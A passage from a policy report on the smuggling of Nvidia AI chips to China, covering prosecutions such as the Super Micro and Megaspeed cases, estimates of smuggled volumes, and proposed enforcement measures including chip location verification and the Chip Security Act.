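| Earthmade, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers with A100s and H100s | About 8,500 | False end users in Malaysia and Singapore | Lui charged |

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, but the court kept the records sealed until December, when prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Hsu paid for about $53 million worth, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. His sentencing was due in February 2026.

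Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan face separate charges. Prosecutors say an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia labels in May 2025, the day before federal agents seized the equipment. Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company whose owner is based in Beijing, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the chips and told them not to reveal that China was the destination.

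Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the three men of deceiving the companies that supplied the servers. That is an offence under Singaporean law wherever the servers ended up, so the charges do not depend on American export law. A conviction would establish that the buyers lied about the end user, but might not establish how many chips reached China.

The Super Micro case is by far the largest. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The indictment calls Super Micro only "the U.S. Manufacturer". According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the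 defendants had workers repack many of them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

The buyer then had to account for servers it no longer had. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker set up thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in a warehouse before a Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers from the real machines. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun also made false statements to the inspecting officer.

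Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027, which would leave him time to testify against others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026, but no verdict appears to have been reported. Chang remains a fugitive.

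Super Micro is not a defendant. In August, after an independent review, it said its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement covers only current managers, so it excludes Liaw, who has left the board. The press has reported that servers went to Alibaba through a company in Thailand, but Alibaba denies this.

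The nine defendants in the Taiwanese indictment have ties to Nvidia, Super Micro and three other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. If the charges in Taiwan and New York are true, some of the people best placed to notice false end users helped to invent them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was once part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. It became a cloud provider in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports, it also became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, took a controlling stake in 2023. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

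No court has ruled that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and American prosecutors had not announced any charges against it by early December 2026.

The US Commerce and Justice Departments described their inquiry into Megaspeed in a joint statement in mid-November. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after it noticed "suspicious activity" while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of all direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) reports that American export-control agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed together in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

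The statement confirms an inquiry and includes a promise to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but it contains no finding that chips went to China. Singapore's police do not appear to have published their findings either.

American officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has not confirmed it.

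The most specific press evidence comes from a Bloomberg investigation, quoted by Epoch AI. It reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Depending on the chip models, the imports equal 136,000 to 309,000 H100-equivalents, and the equipment Nvidia catalogued equals 86,000 to 196,000.

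Epoch AI thinks most of the missing 50,000 chips are B200s and estimates their total computing power at 111,000 H100-equivalents. But Megaspeed may have had chips in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia did not check, and may have legally resold some to other companies in the region. Epoch AI therefore allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

According to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that another company linked to Alice Huang had helped smuggle Nvidia chips to a data centre in Shanghai. If the report is correct, it strengthens the suspicion about her, but it doesn't show where Megaspeed's missing chips went.

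Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and complies with American export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

#### The dispute in Washington

The US government took a long time to restrict Megaspeed, which Nvidia had stopped supplying in June 2025. Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate the company in October 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported putting it on the Entity List "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen". He also criticised Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client and tried to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies" (The Korea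 Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). President Trump later backed Lutnick (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case. A simpler possible explanation for the delay is that Commerce was generally reluctant to provoke Beijing. It had not added any company to the Entity List since October 2025, the month of the trade truce with China, and had also held off listing DeepSeek and CXMT. Such reluctance would explain all these decisions, though it does not rule out pressure from Nvidia as well.

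On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list, with a presumption of denial for licences. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. This judgement of risk needs much less evidence than a conviction. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that one of the seven is a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

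McGuire argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends an Entity List ban to many foreign-made products, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip was now illegal, wherever it was made. BIS is probably right about the best chips because, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains, a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker chips made abroad.

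### Why the court cases are only a floor

To bring a smuggling case, prosecutors need a shipment that somebody noticed, records that link it to China and a defendant they can reach. Smugglers who leave no such records don't appear in court files, so the number of chips proved in court must be lower than the real number. The proved number is currently very low. Hsu's plea covers 1,776 H100-equivalents delivered to China, and Sun's plea supports the account that $510 million worth of servers, or about 29,000 more H100-equivalents, were diverted in spring 2025.

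Epoch AI added up all the allegations for 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The number smuggled to China could be lower, because some allegations may be false and some chips may have left the legal supply chain without reaching China. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89 per cent of the total. Without them it would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, so the total depends heavily on one trial and one investigation.

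### Estimates of the total

The best-known estimate for 2024 is CNAS's median of 140,000 smuggled chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown and records the spread of the results. It modelled two kinds of smuggler. One uses shell companies to buy small lots from resellers. The other sets up a working cloud company, orders directly from chip or server makers and passes on part of what it receives.

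Estimates of how many of these front companies exist and how much they order are largely informed guesses, extrapolated from a few known cases. CNAS also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertisements implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, or chips they did not have.

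ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and estimated another 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 2025. It expected an increase because the B200 had become available and because the three-month ban on the H20 gave Chinese companies more reason to buy illegally.

Epoch AI tried to check the total by estimating smuggling at both the export end and the receiving end. For the export end, it took the number of chips in alleged smuggling cases, reduced it to allow for errors and for chips that never reached China, and divided by the share of smuggling it thought had come to light. Its median estimate of that share was 25 per cent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025.

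That implies roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents in cases that are both known and real. Dividing this by different detection rates shows how much depends on the guess:

130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,300,000

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

130,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 160,000

Epoch AI estimated smuggling at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. The volume per seller is much less certain, and Epoch AI's range runs from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, or about the same in H100-equivalents if most were H100s. After adding an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, Epoch AI estimated 700,000 H100-equivalents.

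Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000. The two results may be based partly on the same chips, so they may not confirm each other independently. For instance, the sellers in the Financial Times investigation offered many Super Micro servers. Epoch AI's estimate from the Chinese end also borrows several assumptions from CNAS, so the three estimates in the table are not fully independent.

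| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

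CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is equivalent to 103,000 H100s because its model includes many older A100s, whereas ChinaTalk treats nearly all of the chips as H100s. Epoch AI's figures are slightly high when measured by total processing performance (TPP), because it counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s rather than 2.27.

Epoch AI found a gap in trade statistics that may reflect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the criminal cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy between 90,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents. Exporters may have hidden the destination while importers, who have less to fear, declared the goods. But customs records often differ for innocent reasons. For example, China may count a server made in Malaysia and shipped through Hong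 Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong. The figures also include servers without AI chips.

In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire points out that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He takes this as a sign of large-scale smuggling. This is weaker evidence than the customs gap, because data centres that legally rent chips to Chinese companies would also raise these countries' imports.

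The highest published estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which said in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware divided this by the power rating of the chip alone and got 2.14 million H200s (2.14 million H100-equivalents) or 1.5 million B200s (3.4 million H100-equivalents). If SemiAnalysis included power for the rest of the server, the total could be as low as 1.15 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion, but neither has published a method that others could check.

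Epoch AI's report gives an estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents. A press account by Fernholz instead attributes to Epoch AI an estimate of two million advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's mix of models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has used a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026 (between 276,000 and 628,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the model). It reached this figure by assuming that smuggled chips would equal 4 per cent of the chips American companies planned to make.

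The evidence best fits a total of several hundred thousand smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025. The total could be as low as a few tens of thousands only if the largest allegations were mostly wrong and the authorities had caught nearly everyone else. A total above 1.5 million would mean that at least nine-tenths of the trade had escaped both prosecutors and reporters, which is possible but needs better evidence than an unexplained number of gigawatts.

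Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China and 3 per cent of the world's. They matter a great deal to Chinese developers, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling can supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American companies.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia has long played the problem down. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of chips being diverted, and argued that Nvidia's newest systems, which weigh well over a tonne, were too big to smuggle. Two months later the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips had reached China in three months, though it found no evidence that Nvidia had taken part in the trade. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia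 AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* quotes Nvidia as saying that data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products.

Huang's claim that there was no evidence did not hold up for long. Five months later, Hsu admitted to smuggling that was under way when Huang spoke, and Sun has since pleaded guilty in a much larger case. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, weeks after Huang's remarks, although a company may reasonably stop sales on suspicion alone.

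Size has not been much of an obstacle either. Most of the servers in the criminal cases hold eight chips and travel as ordinary air or sea freight. The Financial Times also found distributors offering the GB200, which Nvidia sells mainly in the kind of rack Huang had in mind.

Nvidia's argument about support is stronger. A buyer of smuggled chips has no warranty, may not get help when thousands of them fail to work together, and has to find spares on the black market. These problems grow with the size of the cluster, so they probably deter companies from using smuggled chips in their largest training sites. They matter less for a few dozen servers that run trained models. Chinese resellers let customers test the racks before taking them away, and one told the Financial Times that there was no shortage of goods.

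It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies have trained leading models on smuggled chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights of several Chinese models and found signs that DeepSeek had trained V4, and Moonshot had trained Kimi K3, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios, citing American intelligence, has also said that Moonshot used banned chips. But Fernholz points out that the chips may have been in a data centre abroad, where renting them was legal at the time.

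Chinese buyers have kept paying at least 50% more for chips than American buyers do, even though smuggled chips come without a warranty. Nvidia may be right that this is a poor way to build a data centre, but Huawei's chips and licensed H200s were both scarce, so the buyers had few better options.

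## How diversion is detected and punished

Investigators have usually pieced together chip smuggling from payment and shipping records, long after the chips were gone. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly responsible for catching it sooner, but it also polices exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other goods. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, compared with about $191 million in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would leave it short of resources, and describe its technology as outdated.

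### A small agency and a large trade

BIS's entire requested budget would come to about $76 for each of the 5.9 million AI chips (23 million H100-equivalents) that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The servers in the Super Micro case cost more than five times the whole budget.

In the mid-2020s BIS had fewer than 200 criminal investigators in the United States and about a dozen export control officers abroad. According to CNAS, one of those officers covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. BIS carries out roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year across every kind of controlled export. In each check, an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that it exists and has the goods.

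American officials usually need the host government's agreement to check a foreign company in person. China's Commerce Ministry has often delayed these checks. Since October 2022, if a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS's policy has been to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes the company harder to supply. If the check is still blocked after another 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List.

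Money is only one of the constraints on enforcement. Adding a company to the Entity List costs little, so a bigger budget would probably not have prevented the delay of more than a year before BIS listed Megaspeed.

### What a seller has to know

Civil liability for an unlicensed export is generally strict, so a company that ships a chip without a required licence is liable even if it made an honest mistake. But if the first shipment needed no licence, as with an H100 server sent to Malaysia before November 2026, the supplier was liable for a later diversion to China only if it had "knowledge" of the plan.

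As under the remote access rule, being aware of a high probability of diversion counts as knowledge, and deliberate ignorance is no excuse. Red flags are facts that should prompt a seller to ask questions, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business or equipment unsuited to its stated destination. A seller who notices one must get a satisfactory answer, apply for a licence or give up the sale. A company also may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

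This standard works well against a long-inactive company like Hsu's that suddenly orders millions of dollars' worth of H100s, but badly against a real cloud company that uses some of its chips in its own data centres and sells the rest, because each order looks normal. Resale weakens the standard further, since Nvidia may know only the distributor, while the reseller knows all the facts that would raise suspicion.

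The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries should make sellers more careful, because an exporter that ships there without a licence or a valid exemption is liable regardless of what it knew.

For each violation, BIS can fine a company up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion over roughly $500 million worth of wafers. BIS can also ban a company from dealing in American goods, which would ruin most server makers. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, but prosecutors have to prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

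Large American companies have reason to fear these penalties. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for about $45 million in sales to a Chinese military university. Some of its employees knew the customer was using another name. A shell company in Hong Kong has much less to fear, because it can close before it is fined and its owner can avoid extradition.

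### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald examine ten methods that BIS or private companies could put in place within about a year. They rate a method "high" if even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would struggle to evade it, "medium" if a sophisticated smuggler could evade it, and "low" if a smuggler with moderate resources could. The ratings are their judgements, since nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers.

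| Method | Who would perform it | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the chip is** | | | |
| Export document checks | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspections | BIS or auditor | High | Cost; staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Guided video tours | BIS or auditor | Medium | The company's staff hold the camera |
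| Random return requests | BIS or auditor | High | Needs a register of chips and secure storage abroad |
| Response delay | Chip makers, exporters and users | High | Misses chips in transit or offline |
| **Who the user is** | | | |
| Enhanced customer checks | Exporter or auditor | Medium | Gaps in ownership databases |
| Audits of those checks | Auditor, with BIS review | Medium | Exporters may leave out the customers who matter |
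| **What the use is** | | | |
| Comparison with the customer's business | Auditor | Low | Plausible front companies |
| Audits of rented computing power | Cloud provider, then BIS or auditor | Medium | Customers can split work among providers |

#### Finding the chip

To check export documents, an auditor picks chips at random and follows each one through its licence, invoice, freight papers and warehouse records, looking for quantities or addresses that don't match. Software could do much of the reading. These records are easiest to follow when an American company sells directly to the final customer, but most smuggled chips pass through resellers.

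On-site inspectors compare the serial numbers in the data centre with those on record. BIS knows what a buyer has received, but its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory of what is there now. Inspectors also need to know who they are dealing with. According to the Super Micro indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies name their representatives before the visit, and that inspectors check labels for tampering as well as testing the machines.

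Inspecting a site by video is cheaper than visiting it. A fixed camera can sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware, and each camera can be placed in view of another so that nobody can cover it unnoticed. If a site has no fixed cameras, an employee can carry one around while the auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as which rack to open or which code to hold up, which make a fake harder to prepare.

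These visits do not reveal undeclared sites. Nuclear inspectors discovered this limit in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities and the agency failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Likewise, even a perfect inspection of a data centre in Johor would not reveal an undeclared warehouse.

Under a more unusual proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. Owners would have to use an established courier, to make it harder to send a chip from another country. Embassy staff would check each chip and send it back. This would disrupt a data centre very little, because engineers already replace some chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre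 found that engineers replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

A few requests would be enough to expose a large theft. If a share *f* of a buyer's chips is missing, the probability that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10 per cent of a buyer's chips were missing, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have a 96 per cent chance of discovering this by asking to see 30 chips chosen at random. If a third were missing, ten requests would give a 98 per cent chance. These odds are almost the same whether the buyer has 5,000 chips or 100,000. But if only 1 per cent were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance, so the method is much better at catching a fake cloud company than at catching an employee who sells a few servers. Embassy staff would also have to recognise a different chip with a copied serial number.

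#### Identifying the user and the use

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address and accounts. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald want them to also identify the customer's owners, directors and data-centre addresses, and search for links to companies on the Entity List and other restricted lists. Commercial databases can reveal these links quickly if someone has recorded them. Even a good check covers only the customer's situation at the time of sale, and its owners can change later.

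An outside auditor could then confirm that the exporter made these checks. BIS would compare the auditors' reports with licences and shipping records, and look for large customers with no report. The comparison would more easily catch an exporter that forgot a customer than one that recorded a single large buyer as several small ones.

Checking how customers use chips is harder. An auditor can compare a customer's stated purpose with its business, for example by asking why a small biology laboratory needs thousands of chips. A smuggler can get around this check by setting up a company that would plausibly need that many.

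For rented chips, the provider's billing records are more useful. A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done:

operations = peak operations per second × average utilisation × seconds × number of chips

This gives about 8 × 10^23 operations for 757 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days. The November 2026 rule is easier to apply because it depends only on the number and type of chips. Customers can split their work among providers, a weakness Ansari also notes. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud.

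### Timing a chip's reply

Of the methods they rate "high", only response delay could watch very large numbers of chips without anyone visiting or moving them. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The steps are:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the result back.
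3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this chip replied and that nobody recorded the reply earlier.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in the time it took.

The signal has to go both ways, so the maximum distance is half of what light covers in the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the calculation is:

300,000 km per second × 0.002 seconds ÷ 2 = 300 km

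Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least

2 × 2,600 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 17 milliseconds

so the chip can't be in Hong Kong. In optical fibre, light travels at only about 200,000 km per second, which raises the minimum to about 26 milliseconds. The cautious calculation still uses the speed of light in empty space, because a smuggler might use radio links, which are faster than fibre.

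A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. The 300 km circle around Singapore also includes Johor and several Indonesian islands, so the test could rule out China without showing which country the chip was in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

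GPS is much more precise but less suitable. Its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

#### What the method needs

Recent AI chips already contain a secret key, which they use to prove their identity. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. Someone who extracted it could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen, making the chip appear to be in Singapore. Ansari argues that no hardware can resist every attack, so governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do. Such hardware works only if someone later examines the chip.

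Location checks based on reply times need trusted servers close to the chips. Suppose honest replies from a data centre in Malaysia sometimes take 30 milliseconds to reach Singapore because of poor routing, and the checker accepts anything up to that limit. A smuggler with a nearly straight fibre line from Hong Kong could answer in 26 or 27 milliseconds and pass. A server closer to the data centre allows a tighter limit. The servers also have to be secure, since anyone who controlled one could report false times.

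*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining timing checks with a central register of chips. Without a register, nobody would know which chips are supposed to be in Malaysia.

The register also helps with chips that never connect to the internet, whether because a smuggler keeps the servers offline or because the chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. If the law requires every registered chip to report, investigators have a reason to visit when one doesn't. Some of these chips will be broken or in secure networks with no outside connection, so someone still has to find out why each one isn't reporting.

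Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the chip software at less than $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The summary of the 2024 IAPS study they cite gives a lower figure of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a solution for several years. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 460 H200s (460 H100-equivalents). CSET found response timing more cost-effective than physical inspections, although it recommends adding a small number of inspections.

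Researchers have built rudimentary prototypes on H100s, but no one appears to have published a large field test against people trying to cheat.

### Nvidia's software and a 5G proposal

In December 2025 Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the software could show which country a chip was in, but Nvidia did not say whether it would work against smuggling. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service.

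On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software, which had been optional for customers until then (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, which would be equivalent to at least 227,000 H100s if they were all B200s. The chips covered are less than 2 per cent of those Nvidia is likely to make in 2026. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

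The requirement would have applied to Megaspeed, but not to a shell company that claims to be buying servers for its own offices. The software runs on the H100 and H200, the chips that appear most often in the criminal cases, but it provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin models.

In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) object that an operator can switch off a program running on its own servers. They propose building a 5G radio into the same package as the AI chip. A licensed phone company would run a small private 5G network at each approved data centre, and the chip would answer timing checks over that network without using the operator's computers.

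The main benefit is more consistent timing. Every millisecond by which honest replies vary gives a smuggler about 100 km of fibre to hide behind. In simulations, replies over a specially configured 5G network varied by 2.6 milliseconds, so the hidden distance would be about

200,000 km per second × 0.0026 seconds ÷ 2 = 260 km

The system rejected every reply sent through a fibre link of 300 km. With ordinary 5G it could do so only from 2,000 km.

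The proposed chip would also stop computing if it went too long without passing a check. One legitimate reply in a thousand would fail, so a failure would only pause the chip until it passed another check, and the system would alert officials after nine failures in the last thousand checks. Rajaraman and colleagues have simulated only one device on an otherwise empty network, and have not tested their defence against a fake base station. The scheme needs new chips and a private phone network at every site, so it could not cover chips already sold.

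### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a version in the Senate. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days, followed by a study of further security measures. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

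The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment by the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, that would have the government study the costs of different mechanisms and recommend ones that are feasible and keep American technology in the lead.

By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, though the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed to keep it in the final text. That text also includes a bill to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another to tighten controls on chip-making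 machines. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act is likely to become law, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

Under the act, the Commerce Department must require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Infobae, a company could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. Supporters present this choice as a strength. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, says the bill requires no particular technology and allows periodic audits of data centres that are not connected to the internet. But a sworn statement gives little assurance when the buyer has already lied about the end user, so the act's effectiveness will depend largely on which methods the department accepts for risky buyers.

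#### Nvidia's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, as saying that Nvidia's representatives responded in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

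Nvidia now advertises its own tracking tool, which largely settles the dispute about whether tracking is feasible. Its reliability is still in question, because a system that works for cooperative customers may fail against smugglers. Trade associations want proof that tracking works worldwide before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Starting with exports to the countries where BIS sees the highest risk of diversion would partly address both concerns.

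Nvidia has also warned against building hidden controls into chips, summing up its position in August 2025 as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A remote off switch would give hackers a target, and foreign customers might not trust a chip that another government could disable. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill rules out kill switches, and Infobae confirms that the required system would show only where chips are. But customers may still worry about later rules, since Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would make every advanced chip verify a licence before connecting. China's internet regulator mentioned American tracking proposals when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, so the proposals alone have already given Beijing an argument against buying American chips.

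Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of the compute inside China. If that is even roughly right, it is hard to accept Nvidia's claim in October 2026 that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already has.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, concedes that smugglers could fool tracking software. It argues that a cheap check would still deter them, especially from supplying large data centres, where they would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

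### Auditors, informants and hidden trackers

Most of these methods need more people than BIS has. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors to inspect data centres and review customer checks. BIS already uses private laboratories to test H200s before they go to China. An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays may hesitate to report a good client. BIS could limit this risk by assigning the auditors itself, repeating some of their inspections and withdrawing accreditation from auditors who miss obvious problems.

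Informants could expose smuggling that inspectors can't find. Smuggling thousands of servers takes warehouse workers, drivers, accountants and salespeople, any of whom may know enough to report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would create a reward programme at BIS modelled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. In large cases, the commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects. At those rates, someone who had reported Cadence could have received between $14 million and $42 million. The incentive is much weaker if the smuggler is a shell company with no money to pay a fine.

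Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers that they suspected the buyer would send to China. They put the trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. A tracker can follow the servers in transit, when the chips can't respond to a timing check, and can provide evidence for a prosecution. But officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and smugglers know to look for trackers. In one criminal case Reuters described, a suspect told another to search a delivery of servers carefully for trackers.

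### Making smuggling expensive

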